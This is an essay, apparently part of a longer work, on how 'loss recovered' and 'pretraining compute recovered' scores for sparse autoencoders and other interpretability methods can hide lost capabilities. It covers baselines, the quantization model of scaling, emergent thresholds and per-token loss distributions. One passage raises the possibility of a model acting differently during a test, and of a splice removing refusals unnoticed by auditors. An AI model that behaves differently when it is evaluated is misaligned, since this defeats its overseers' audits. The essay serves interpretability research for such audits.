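# Whether the last few percent of unrecovered loss holds a model's most important capabilities

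## What "loss recovered" measures and what it leaves over

Loss recovered is a score for explanations of a language model's internal workings. Researchers replace the part of the model under study with the explanation, run the altered model on ordinary text and measure how much worse its predictions become. A score of 100% means that the altered model predicts the text as well, on average, as the original did. Published scores often lie between 95% and 99.9%, but how much they leave unexplained depends on what the missing few percent contains. It might be a slight worsening of all the model's predictions, or it might be much of what the model knows about obscure subjects, its ability to work through a hard problem, or the behaviour that a safety auditor is looking for.

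### The splicing test

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average, over many positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. Each added nat divides the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens by about 2.7.

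On the way to these probabilities the model passes long vectors of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. Single entries in these vectors seldom have a clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations in terms of a large learned dictionary, whose entries researchers hope to find easier to interpret. Given an activation vector x, the SAE picks out a few entries, called features, assigns each a strength, and adds them up:

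x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is one feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Training reduces the squared distance between x and the sum on the right, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features low. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error.

This training does not use the model's predictions, and a small reconstruction error does little to guarantee that the predictions would survive. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside a single direction. Nearly all the variance lay along that direction because of a few abnormally large activation values, so the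 99.96% figure, though accurate, mostly measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations along it.

Splicing tests the predictions directly. An appendix to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure, there with 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens each. The researchers run the model over the same text three times. In the original run they leave the model alone and record its loss. In the spliced run they intercept the activations at one chosen point, swap in the SAE's reconstruction of them, and let the later layers work from that. In the ablated run they swap in a vector of zeros at the same point, which stands for an explanation with no content at all. Delisle and Tan call the rise in loss from the original run to the spliced run the splice cost. Loss recovered sets this cost against the damage that ablation does:

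loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The fraction on the right is the unrecovered loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses the same definition, with zeros as the baseline.

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss 3 and the ablated loss 13. Splicing raises the loss by 1 nat and ablation raises it by 11, so the loss recovered is 10/11, or about 91%. Yet the spliced model is much worse than the original, because the typical probability it gives the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

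In practice, splicing in an SAE mostly raises loss by less than that. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated released SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small that raised loss by 0.142 nats and scored 98.6%, one for Pythia-160m that raised it by 0.404 nats and scored 94.5%, and one for Gemma-2-2B that raised it by 0.031 nats and scored 99.7%. Dividing each increase by the unrecovered share shows that the full percentage scale spans roughly 7 to 10 nats, so one percentage point in these models represents 0.07 to 0.1 nats. The percentage is still a standard column in results tables, and the scores in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) run from 98.2% to 99.7%.

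### The choice of baseline

The denominator of the formula depends on how badly the model fails when researchers delete the activations, not on the SAE. When they delete the residual stream, the running sum through which each layer passes its results to later ones, the model fails almost completely. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with an original loss of 1.97 nats on their text. Zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to between 10.5 and 27.9 nats, depending on the layer. At three of the five layers they tested, the model did worse than if it had guessed evenly over 50,000 tokens. If splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 1 nat, the score would be 88% recovered at layer 20 and 96% at layer 28, only because zeroing the activations raises the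 loss more at layer 28.

Smaller components have the opposite problem. At layer 4 of the same model, zeroing the MLP (the sub-layer that processes each position separately) raised the loss by only 0.08 nats, against 11.1 for the residual stream. A splice that raised the average loss by 0.05 nats would therefore score 34% at the MLP but 99.5% at the residual stream.

The usual alternative is mean ablation, in which researchers replace the activations with their average over a dataset. This does less damage because the later layers at least receive a familiar kind of vector. If mean ablation gives a loss of 7 nats where zero ablation gave 13, the same splice, with the same loss of 3, scores 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The unrecovered share more than doubles, from 9% to 20%, although the SAE and the spliced model haven't changed. The example also shows the problem with zero ablation. Against that baseline,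 the average vector itself would score 6/11, or 55%, even though it is the same for every text and contains no information about any of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out more generally that as an SAE uses fewer and fewer features, its score tends to zero under a mean baseline but to some positive value under a zero baseline. They consider mean ablation better justified.

They still reported the zero-based score. Conmy, a co-author, explained on the forum LessWrong that they did so mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because a zero baseline is a bit easier to explain. The choice was harmless for their purpose, because at a fixed point in a fixed model, the zero-based score, the mean-based score and the plain increase in loss from splicing in the SAE differ only by a shift and a rescaling, so they all rank competing SAEs in the same order. But the percentage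 can mislead readers who take it as the share of the model that researchers can explain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues object in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that even a very poor explanation can score high under zero ablation. Their own SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

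A score can exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this at one attention layer of Gemma-7B, where replacing the activations with their mean also lowered the loss below the original model's. They attributed this to a difference between the text they used and the text Google had trained the model on. Loss recovered is always measured on a particular body of text, and a model may have abilities that it rarely or never uses on that text.

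### What would make the remainder disproportionate

When Bricken and colleagues defined the score that later researchers adopted, they warned that thinking in fractions of loss may mislead. They expected a long tail of features, with each further reduction in loss requiring more features than the last. If so, a large share of a model's features could sit in the final few percent. They did not measure this tail, but their results fit it. In a single-layer model, a dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one 32 times as large recovered 94.5%.

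However, many features may not add up to much capability, so the claim needs to be more precise. The unrecovered loss is disproportionately important if a nat of it accounts for more capability, or more safety-relevant behaviour, than a nat that the spliced model recovers.

Splice cost is an average over tokens, so very different patterns of harm can produce the same number. Suppose it is 0.1 nats. On the even-spread view, nearly every prediction gets slightly worse, and a token that had a probability of 50% now has about 45%. On the concentration view, most predictions stay the same and a few important ones get much worse. If loss rises by 10 nats on one token in a hundred and doesn't change on the rest, the average increase is still 0.1 nats, but the probability of the right answer on that one token has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. A spliced model may also predict some tokens better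 than the original did, which can offset the harm to others in the average.

Researchers can tell these patterns apart by recording the change in loss on each token before averaging. A skewed pattern would not by itself show that the splice affects some kinds of token disproportionately. One kind may account for a large share of the loss added by the splice simply because the activations at that point matter a lot for predicting it, and it will then account for a large share of the recovered loss too. The effect is disproportionate only if its share of the added loss is larger than its share of the recovered loss.

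The concentration view has three versions, which differ on which predictions collapse and could be true or false independently. The first concerns rare tokens, such as surnames, technical terms and less common scripts. Leaving out a feature that is active once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to an SAE's average training error, so a dictionary of limited size may well lack it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model. If a splice raised the loss by 5 nats on every one of those tokens and nowhere else, the average loss would rise by 0.0065 nats, and against a range of 11 nats the score would still be 99.94%. This example is hypothetical, since their SAE did contain features for Arabic. The concentration view would gain support if the per-token increase in loss grew steeply as tokens became rarer, and faster than their share of the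 recovered loss, whereas a roughly equal increase for common and rare tokens would favour the even-spread view.

Another version of the claim concerns hard reasoning, where success depends on a chain of steps, but evenly spread harm can also ruin a long chain. If splicing lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, which adds about 0.02 nats of loss per step, the chance of getting fifty steps right in a row falls from 61% to 22%. Both views therefore predict poor results in mathematics. Comparing the spliced model with a weaker, unspliced model that has the same average loss would be more informative. If the two do about equally well on every kind of task, the harm is probably general. If the spliced model matches the weaker one on simple recall but does much worse on multi-step problems, then either the remainder held something that reasoning in particular requires, or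 the splice itself disturbs reasoning in a way that has little to do with missing content.

Safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or acting differently during a test, is the most weakly related to the loss, because researchers usually compute the loss on general text, which rarely calls for such behaviour. A splice could in principle eliminate a model's refusals and still score 99.9%, or it could raise the loss by half a nat and leave the refusals intact. Evidence must therefore come from prompts that call for the behaviour. If refusals disappeared in a spliced model whose general abilities had barely changed, that would support the concentration view. If refusals weakened only in proportion to everything else, that would support the even-spread view.

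## How much capability a few percent of loss can hold

### The argument from model generations

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It can continue a sentence grammatically, but it is of little use for programming or exam questions, both of which GPT-4 could handle in 2023. Yet the two models are close together on the loss-recovered scale, which is a main reason some researchers distrust scores in the high nineties.

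Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated this point in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue on LessWrong. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations from its parts. Buck Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap in loss between mean ablation and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very high without covering anything that makes GPT-4 smart. Much of the loss depends on grammar and common phrases, which small models already predict well. Ablation ruins these predictions too, so an explanation gets most of its score from restoring them. Neel Nanda, who was more hopeful about the field, agreed that basic syntax accounts for much of the loss.

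Ryan Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would leave a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The baseline for this score was a unigram or bigram model, which predicts each token from overall word frequencies or from the single token before it. This baseline is stricter than zero ablation because it already accounts for how common each word is. Greenblatt said the numbers needed double-checking, and took about 99% as the right threshold for large models. Greenblatt worried that an explanation covering 90% of performance might cover only abilities that had never posed a safety concern.

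This comparison shows how much could be missing from a 98% explanation, but not that it is missing. Greenblatt allowed that such an explanation might include a good deal of what is specific to GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the percentage. Nanda proposed scoring explanations on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the old score. If the weaker model scores 90% on the original scale and the explanation scores 98%, the explanation covers 80% of the difference. That number is more sobering, but it comes from the same average over tokens and adds no information about which tokens had higher loss.

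Greenblatt has also described when a high score would be reassuring. A very good understanding of part of a model should account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to it, and the remaining bits should not be predictably more or less important, per bit, than those already understood. Roughly, an AI built from that understanding should work as well as the original would have after 90% of its training. Greenblatt expected this to require a loss score well above 99%. The requirement about importance is needed because, if the last tenth of training produced the behaviour an auditor is looking for, an explanation could meet the 90% requirement and still be useless for the audit.

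### Measuring the gap in training compute

Greenblatt's standard, pretraining compute recovered, converts the spliced model's loss into a share of the original training compute. It is the share the original model had used when it reached that same loss. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has argued for a measure of this kind because the same rise in loss matters more when the loss is already low. Bushnaq considers a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

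The reason lies in the shape of the training curve. Loss falls with training compute C roughly as a power law:

L = E + kC^(−β)

Here E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and k and β are constants that researchers fit to data. If splicing adds s nats to a model with loss L, the share of the compute that would have given the same loss is

((L − E) / (L − E + s))^(1/β)

Suppose E is 1 nat and β is 0.1. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats doubles the reducible part from 0.5 to 1, and a model needs only about a thousandth of the compute to reach the higher loss. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 nats increases the reducible part from 3.5 to 4, and the model still needs about a quarter of the compute. On a loss-recovered scale that spans ten nats, both rises lower the score by five points.

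Gao and colleagues proposed the compute measure in 2024 and reported its best-known figure, 10% for GPT-4. They spliced an SAE with 16 million features into a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Bushnaq extrapolated from published scaling curves and guessed that most other SAEs of that period would leave a model with 1% to 10% of its compute, or less. Researchers who want to trace a whole computation must splice SAEs into several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

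*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison of the two scales, because it reports both loss and compute share under several conditions for a decomposed four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method decomposes the model's weights, whereas an SAE reconstructs its activations. It expresses each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, plus a matrix for whatever the pieces miss. A separate network estimates how much each piece matters for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, one penalty pushes these ratings towards zero. Other penalties discourage changes in the model's predictions when the method weakens or removes pieces with low ratings, both at random and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

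The trained decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 have a rating above zero on an average token. Researchers can run the decomposed model in several ways, depending on what they do with the remaining pieces, and the table shows four. Its last column is calculated from the published losses, using even guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens as the baseline. Even guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, or 8.1 above the original model's.

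| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered against uniform guessing (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover matrices | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Low-rated pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% | 98.4% |
| Only pieces rated above 0 | 2.94 | 12% | 97.2% |
| Only pieces rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% | 96.2% |

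The version with all the pieces is hardly an explanation, because all 10,000 run on every token. The claim that about 205 pieces suffice for an average token refers to the version that keeps only pieces rated above zero, which recovers 97% of the loss but 12% of the compute. Most of the fall in compute happens near the top of the loss scale. Dropping from 99.9% to 98.4% of the loss recovered removes more than half of the training compute, and the next two points remove only another fifth. By this table, meeting Greenblatt's standard of 90% of the compute would require the loss to increase by less than 0.01 nats.

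Even the weakest version would look excellent against a more heavily damaged baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues found that zeroing all the decomposed weight matrices moves the model's predictions about 67 nats away from the original's in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the loss rose by a similar amount, the 3.02-nat version would score about 99.5% against that baseline.

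The compute figures can overstate the damage. When 27% of a model's compute is recovered, its loss has risen by 0.13 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by only 12%. At a loss of 3.02 nats, where 8% of the compute is recovered, that probability is 27% lower than the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues generated text with the different versions and judged most of it similar to the original model's. Late in training, it takes a lot of compute to improve prediction slightly, so a small rise in loss converts to a large share of the compute. The conversion is useful because it compares the damage to a difference between real models, but it does not establish that the additional compute produced anything an auditor should care about.

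The measure also faces practical objections. Arthur Conmy has complained that it takes a lot of compute, since it requires facts about smaller models as well as about the SAE. This may not matter much for a large model, because smaller ones take less compute and many model families already include them. Precision is a harder problem. If a spliced model's loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 nats and β is again 0.1, the formula gives 39% of the compute recovered when the irreducible loss E is 1 nat, but 16% when E is 1.5 nats. An uncertainty of half a nat in E can therefore change the answer by more than a factor of two.

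Bushnaq and colleagues avoided the fit by reading the compute share off their model's own training curve. This requires checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, which outsiders often lack. It also measures something slightly different from what Gao and colleagues described, the compute needed to train some other model to the same loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run often has a higher loss than a model whose training schedule was meant to end at that point, so a reading from the curve may come out higher than one based on finished models. Comparisons between models are weaker still. If a developer trains a small model far past the efficient point, the last stretch of compute lowers the loss very little, so even a splice that raises the loss slightly will seem to throw most of the compute away. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly warn that their own comparison with the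 GPT-4 figure assumes both models used their compute about equally efficiently.

### Whether the missing compute bought the important things

Nanda called Greenblatt's 98% figure compelling but disagreed about what it implied. Nanda thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from GPT-4 being right in a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being 1% better everywhere. An explanation that covered those places might be valuable even if it recovered well under 99% of the loss. Nanda also doubted that explanations would ever reach 99%, because models seemed likely to be large stacks of heuristics with messy interactions, and because replacing activations may itself do some harm.

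The reply helps researchers who can find the crucial places and test their explanation there. The average score alone isn't enough, because an explanation could miss a few of these places entirely and still score almost as well. Nanda and Greenblatt can therefore agree that improvements are concentrated and still reach opposite conclusions about how much an explanation must recover.

For evidence that improvements are concentrated, Nanda cited the quantization model of neural scaling. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed it to reconcile two observations about larger models: their average loss falls smoothly, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not.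 Models learn the most useful quanta first. The frequency with which text calls for a quantum falls as a power law, so that the k-th most used quantum helps on a fraction of tokens

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the loss of a model with the first n quanta exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to the total frequency of the quanta it lacks. That total shrinks as n^(−α), a smooth power law, even though each added quantum lowers it abruptly.

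The model also lets us calculate how many skills a small rise in loss could hide. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083 for a family of open models. Suppose such a model is 1 nat above its minimum loss, its quanta have already lowered its loss by 9 nats, and a splice adds 0.05 nats. The splice then scores 99.5% on a ten-nat scale. If it removed the least-used quanta first, the formula implies that it removed about 44% of all the quanta the model had learned. If it removed quanta at random, the same 0.05 nats would correspond to about 0.6% of them, because a random selection includes some commonly used quanta, whose removal raises the loss more.

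These percentages come from an idealised model, but the gap between them depends much more on which skills the splice removes than on the exact inputs. An SAE of limited size may well lack rare features, so it is plausible that the splice removes the rarest skills first, but the quantization model does not imply that a splice undoes training in reverse order. The conclusion also depends on how skills are counted. Per nat, the rare end of the list contains far more distinct quanta than the common end, so the remainder holds a disproportionate number of skills. If each quantum is weighted by how often ordinary text uses it, the disproportion vanishes, since by assumption every use saves the same amount of loss. Defending the concentration view therefore requires a reason to count skills, or the harm they could do, instead of their uses.

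The evidence for quanta in real language models was mixed from the start. Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly while their average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts, but Michaud and colleagues had designed the data that way. They then recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them. Nanda cited this result from memory as showing that larger models differ mainly in having more tokens with near-zero loss.

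The same data also show much gradual improvement. Tokens with near-zero loss contribute little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. The losses did not fall into two groups of learned and unlearned tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on several quanta, and call them polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size. They also grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would reveal one quantum. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The difference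 is within their estimated error, but that error is 0.2 or more.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed tokens through training instead of comparing finished models. They used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, fell over a fairly short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. The loss on a given token tended to fall at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The researchers could reconstruct the rate at which the overall loss fell by combining one average shape for these drops with the distribution of their timing. Many drops happen early and progressively fewer happen late, and this long tail determines the shape of the smooth overall curve.

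This is much stronger evidence for stepwise learning than existed in 2023, and it supports the idea that a checkpoint with slightly higher loss lacks particular predictions. However, Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which identifies the largest drop but not how many smaller ones there were. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills that may contribute to one token. They found directions in the model's weight space along which the loss is most sharply curved, and estimated how much of each token's improvement came from movement along each direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only the positions of the digits, while grouping them by the curves for separate directions also revealed the skill of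 carrying. Like an average over tokens, a single token's loss can therefore hide a skill that arrives abruptly.

A comparison of two finished models supports the same conclusion. *Small initialization*, which means starting training from smaller random weights than usual, lowers the average loss a little. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this improvement to large gains on a minority of tokens. The gains were greatest on moderately to highly difficult tokens, which the model must combine earlier context to predict. They were smaller on the most difficult tokens, many of which were noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict. If model generations differ in a similar way, the most important tokens are more likely to be ones that depend on context than the rarest strings of text.

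Other theorists dispute how separate the skills are. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a more general model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, an early checkpoint has weak versions of many skills, and the harm from a small rise in loss would be closer to what the even-spread view predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. This error matters when researchers read compute recovered off a training curve.

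Quanta may also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the theory to cases where learning one computation makes another easier or possible. In one artificial task, a network had to combine a component private to that task with one shared by other tasks. Its loss fell to a plateau when it learned the private component and fell again only when it learned the shared one. A splice that damages a shared component could likewise weaken every skill that uses it, including rare skills whose private components survive. Minniti and colleagues tested the extended theory on Boolean puzzles and on turning numerals into English number names, so we can still only guess how skills are structured in a large language model.

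### Abilities that appear below a loss threshold

Research on whole tasks offers more direct evidence that a few tenths of a nat can matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss for more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curves, so loss predicted performance regardless of how a model had reached it. On eight benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. These were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math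 word problems).

To place the threshold on the loss-recovered scale, suppose that splicing raises the loss of one of these models from 2.0 to 2.2 nats. On a ten-nat scale, the spliced model recovers 98% of the loss. If it followed the curves that Du and colleagues found, it would lose all its ability on the exam questions and word problems but keep much of its ability on the easier benchmarks. The missing 2% would then clearly hold important abilities, the hard reasoning and broad knowledge that Greenblatt and Shlegeris feared would be lost.

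Schaeffer and colleagues had already questioned whether such thresholds are real, arguing that sudden abilities are often products of the scoring rule. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so a model's probability for the right option can rise for a long time before its accuracy does. Du and colleagues responded by scoring the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss neared the threshold. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities over all the options, improved earlier, but only from values worse than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. Du and colleagues concluded that the models were still doing no better than guessing during this early improvement.

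Du and colleagues' answer is persuasive for these two benchmarks, though "threshold" suggests more of a jump than they observed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an abrupt improvement once the loss falls below the critical value, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" from there. Either way, a spliced model whose loss rose just above 2.2 nats would lose only the accuracy that the original had gained since passing that point. That may be a few percentage points for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one.

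The threshold also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so 2.2 nats has no special meaning for another model. Du and colleagues held both fixed, along with the architecture, and cite several findings that models with equal loss can differ in ability. Some concern models trained further on a specific task, and one concerns prompted models pretrained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares losses on one body of text with losses on another, and likewise reports that changing the pretraining data shifts the relation substantially, while changing the tokenizer has only a minor effect. A loss value is a good guide to ability among models that learned from the same text in much the same way, but a spliced model did not get its loss that way.

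### Why a spliced model is not a smaller model

A small model and a spliced large model can have the same loss for different reasons. The small model lacks whatever it had no capacity or training time to learn, while the spliced model lacks whichever of the original's abilities the explanation failed to capture. The missing abilities may overlap, since rare skills tend to be lost in both cases, but nothing guarantees that they match.

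Two models with the same loss could differ widely in ability. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats, and an early checkpoint and a spliced version both have a loss of 2.2. The checkpoint matches the original on 96% of tokens but hasn't yet learned the other 4%, where its loss is 5 nats higher. The spliced model's loss is 0.2 nats higher on every token. If the original gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one of the difficult tokens, the checkpoint gives it 0.6% and the spliced model gives it 74%. The spliced model would probably still answer correctly, so it keeps most of the original's abilities.

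The opposite is equally possible. A splice might leave advanced skills almost intact but disrupt one that even GPT-2 small has, such as keeping track of an open bracket, if that skill relies on activations the SAE reconstructs badly. The spliced model would then do worse than the small model on a simple task but better on a difficult one. Pretraining compute recovered would be the same in either case.

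If Greenblatt's estimate is right, a two-point gap could contain up to roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To find out how much a particular splice removes, researchers have to test the spliced model on tasks where the stronger and weaker models differ. Shlegeris suggested choosing tasks on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, and checking whether an explanation of the large model recovers 80% of the gap. Greenblatt gave the example of interview-level problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, of which GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. Greenblatt would be impressed by an explanation that reached 40%, which would recover two-thirds of the gap. Greenblatt expected this to be about as hard for interpretability methods as recovering more than 98% of the loss on ordinary web text, because solving such problems uses so much of the model.

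## Which tokens the lost loss falls on

The ordinary splicing test already produces a loss for each token, and these losses are data on where the harm falls. Testing a spliced model on hard tasks takes benchmarks and extra computation. Yet researchers rarely publish the per-token losses. Karvonen and colleagues call the usual trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, but they too define loss recovered as a single number in their benchmark suite.

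### Signed changes and their distribution

Let p be the probability that the original model gave the token that actually came next, and q the probability that the spliced model gave it. The change in loss on that token is

Δ = ln p − ln q

and the splice cost is the average of Δ over all tokens. The change is positive where the spliced model predicts worse and negative where it predicts better.

Some negative changes are unavoidable, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a sentence could continue with either of two words, and the original model correctly gives them 60% and 40%, while the spliced model gives each 50%. The loss rises by 0.18 nats when the likelier word comes next and falls by 0.22 when the other word does. On average the loss rises by only 0.02 nats, although the spliced model does better in 40% of cases. An improvement on a single token is therefore weak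 evidence that the spliced model has information the original lacks.

Splicing SAEs into a model can even lower its average loss. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When the researchers spliced SAEs trained on the base model into the version tuned for chat, the average loss on users' prompts sometimes fell. They explain that chat tuning teaches the model to write good answers, not to predict what users will type, so it has little reason to predict the prompts well. On such text, an unchanged or lower loss is therefore weak evidence of how much of the model an SAE has captured.

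The table shows three invented splices over 1,000 tokens, each with an average cost of 0.05 nats.

| Change in loss | Mean | Median | 99.5th percentile | Share of all increases that falls on the worst 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 nats on every token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% |
| +5 nats on ten tokens, none on the other 990 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| +0.25 nats on 600 tokens, −0.25 on 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.7% |

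A rise of 0.05 nats leaves the right token with 95% of its former probability, which few users would notice, while a rise of 5 nats divides the probability by about 150. The median and upper percentiles of the per-token rise distinguish these cases, as does the share of the total increase that falls on the worst 1% of tokens. If researchers calculate that share by dividing by the net rise in loss, improvements on other tokens shrink the denominator and the result can exceed 100%. It is safer to divide by the sum of the increases alone.

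Harm concentrated on a few tokens is also harder to measure. If splicing raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a hundred, a random sample of 1,000 tokens will contain ten such tokens on average. But it could easily contain seven or thirteen, which would change the measured increase in loss from splicing by almost a third. A small evaluation could miss a rarer kind of failure altogether.

These statistics don't show that the worst tokens matter. A long tail might consist of forgotten facts, or of page numbers and typing errors, so researchers also have to find out what its tokens have in common.

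### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

The most detailed evidence on the distribution of lost loss across tokens comes from an experiment that Wes Gurnee posted on the Alignment Forum in 2024. He tested whether an SAE's errors are worse than arbitrary errors of the same size. He used GPT-2 small, Joseph Bloom's publicly released SAEs for its residual stream, and 2 million tokens of text in 128-token passages.

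For each activation vector, Gurnee chose a random vector at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction. Gurnee then compared a run of the model that used the reconstructions in place of the activations with a run that used the random vectors. Both replacements are equally far from the true activation, so any difference between the outputs comes from the direction of the error.

The main measure was the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities P for the next token and the altered model's probabilities Q:

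KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln (P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the average rise in loss that the altered model would suffer if the next token really followed the original model's probabilities. It is never negative, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel harm on others. It also detects changes that the loss misses. If both models give the right token 30%, but the original's favourite wrong answer drops from 60% to 5% while another rises from 5% to 60%, the loss doesn't change and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats.

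Whether an explanation should reproduce such changes is debatable. A fall in the probability of the right token probably reflects something the model had learned, whereas a reshuffling of wrong answers could be noise that needs no explanation. Gurnee replied that KL divergence is a reasonable compromise because it mostly ignores changes to tokens to which the original model gave low probability. Gurnee also said the worry is a reason to have good baselines that show how much difference to expect from noise.

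At every layer, the SAE's errors did more damage than random ones, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high and an average rise in loss 2 to 4 times as high. SAEs for the outputs of attention layers did better, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because those outputs are only one contribution to the residual stream.

Gurnee also plotted histograms of the KL divergence on single tokens. The whole distribution for the SAE lay to the right of the one for random vectors, and Gurnee concluded that a few outliers did not cause the higher average. This is the main evidence for the even-spread view. If an SAE's extra harm came from deleting rare pieces of knowledge, the two histograms should have differed only at their right-hand ends.

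However, the histograms compare the SAE's damage with that of random error, and they use a logarithmic scale. A uniform shift on that scale means that the damage is larger by about the same factor everywhere, which doesn't change how concentrated it is. For example, if the KL values follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the worst 1% of tokens account for 9% of the total when one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2.7, and 37% when it corresponds to a factor of 7.4. These shares depend only on the spread, so tripling every value wouldn't change them. The shift therefore counts against the idea that the SAE's *excess* over random error is confined to a few tokens, but the total damage from splicing in the SAE could still be quite concentrated. Gurnee also grouped all values above 1 at the edge of the plot to keep it legible and reported the 99.9th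 percentile separately, so the plot doesn't show the shape of the extreme tail.

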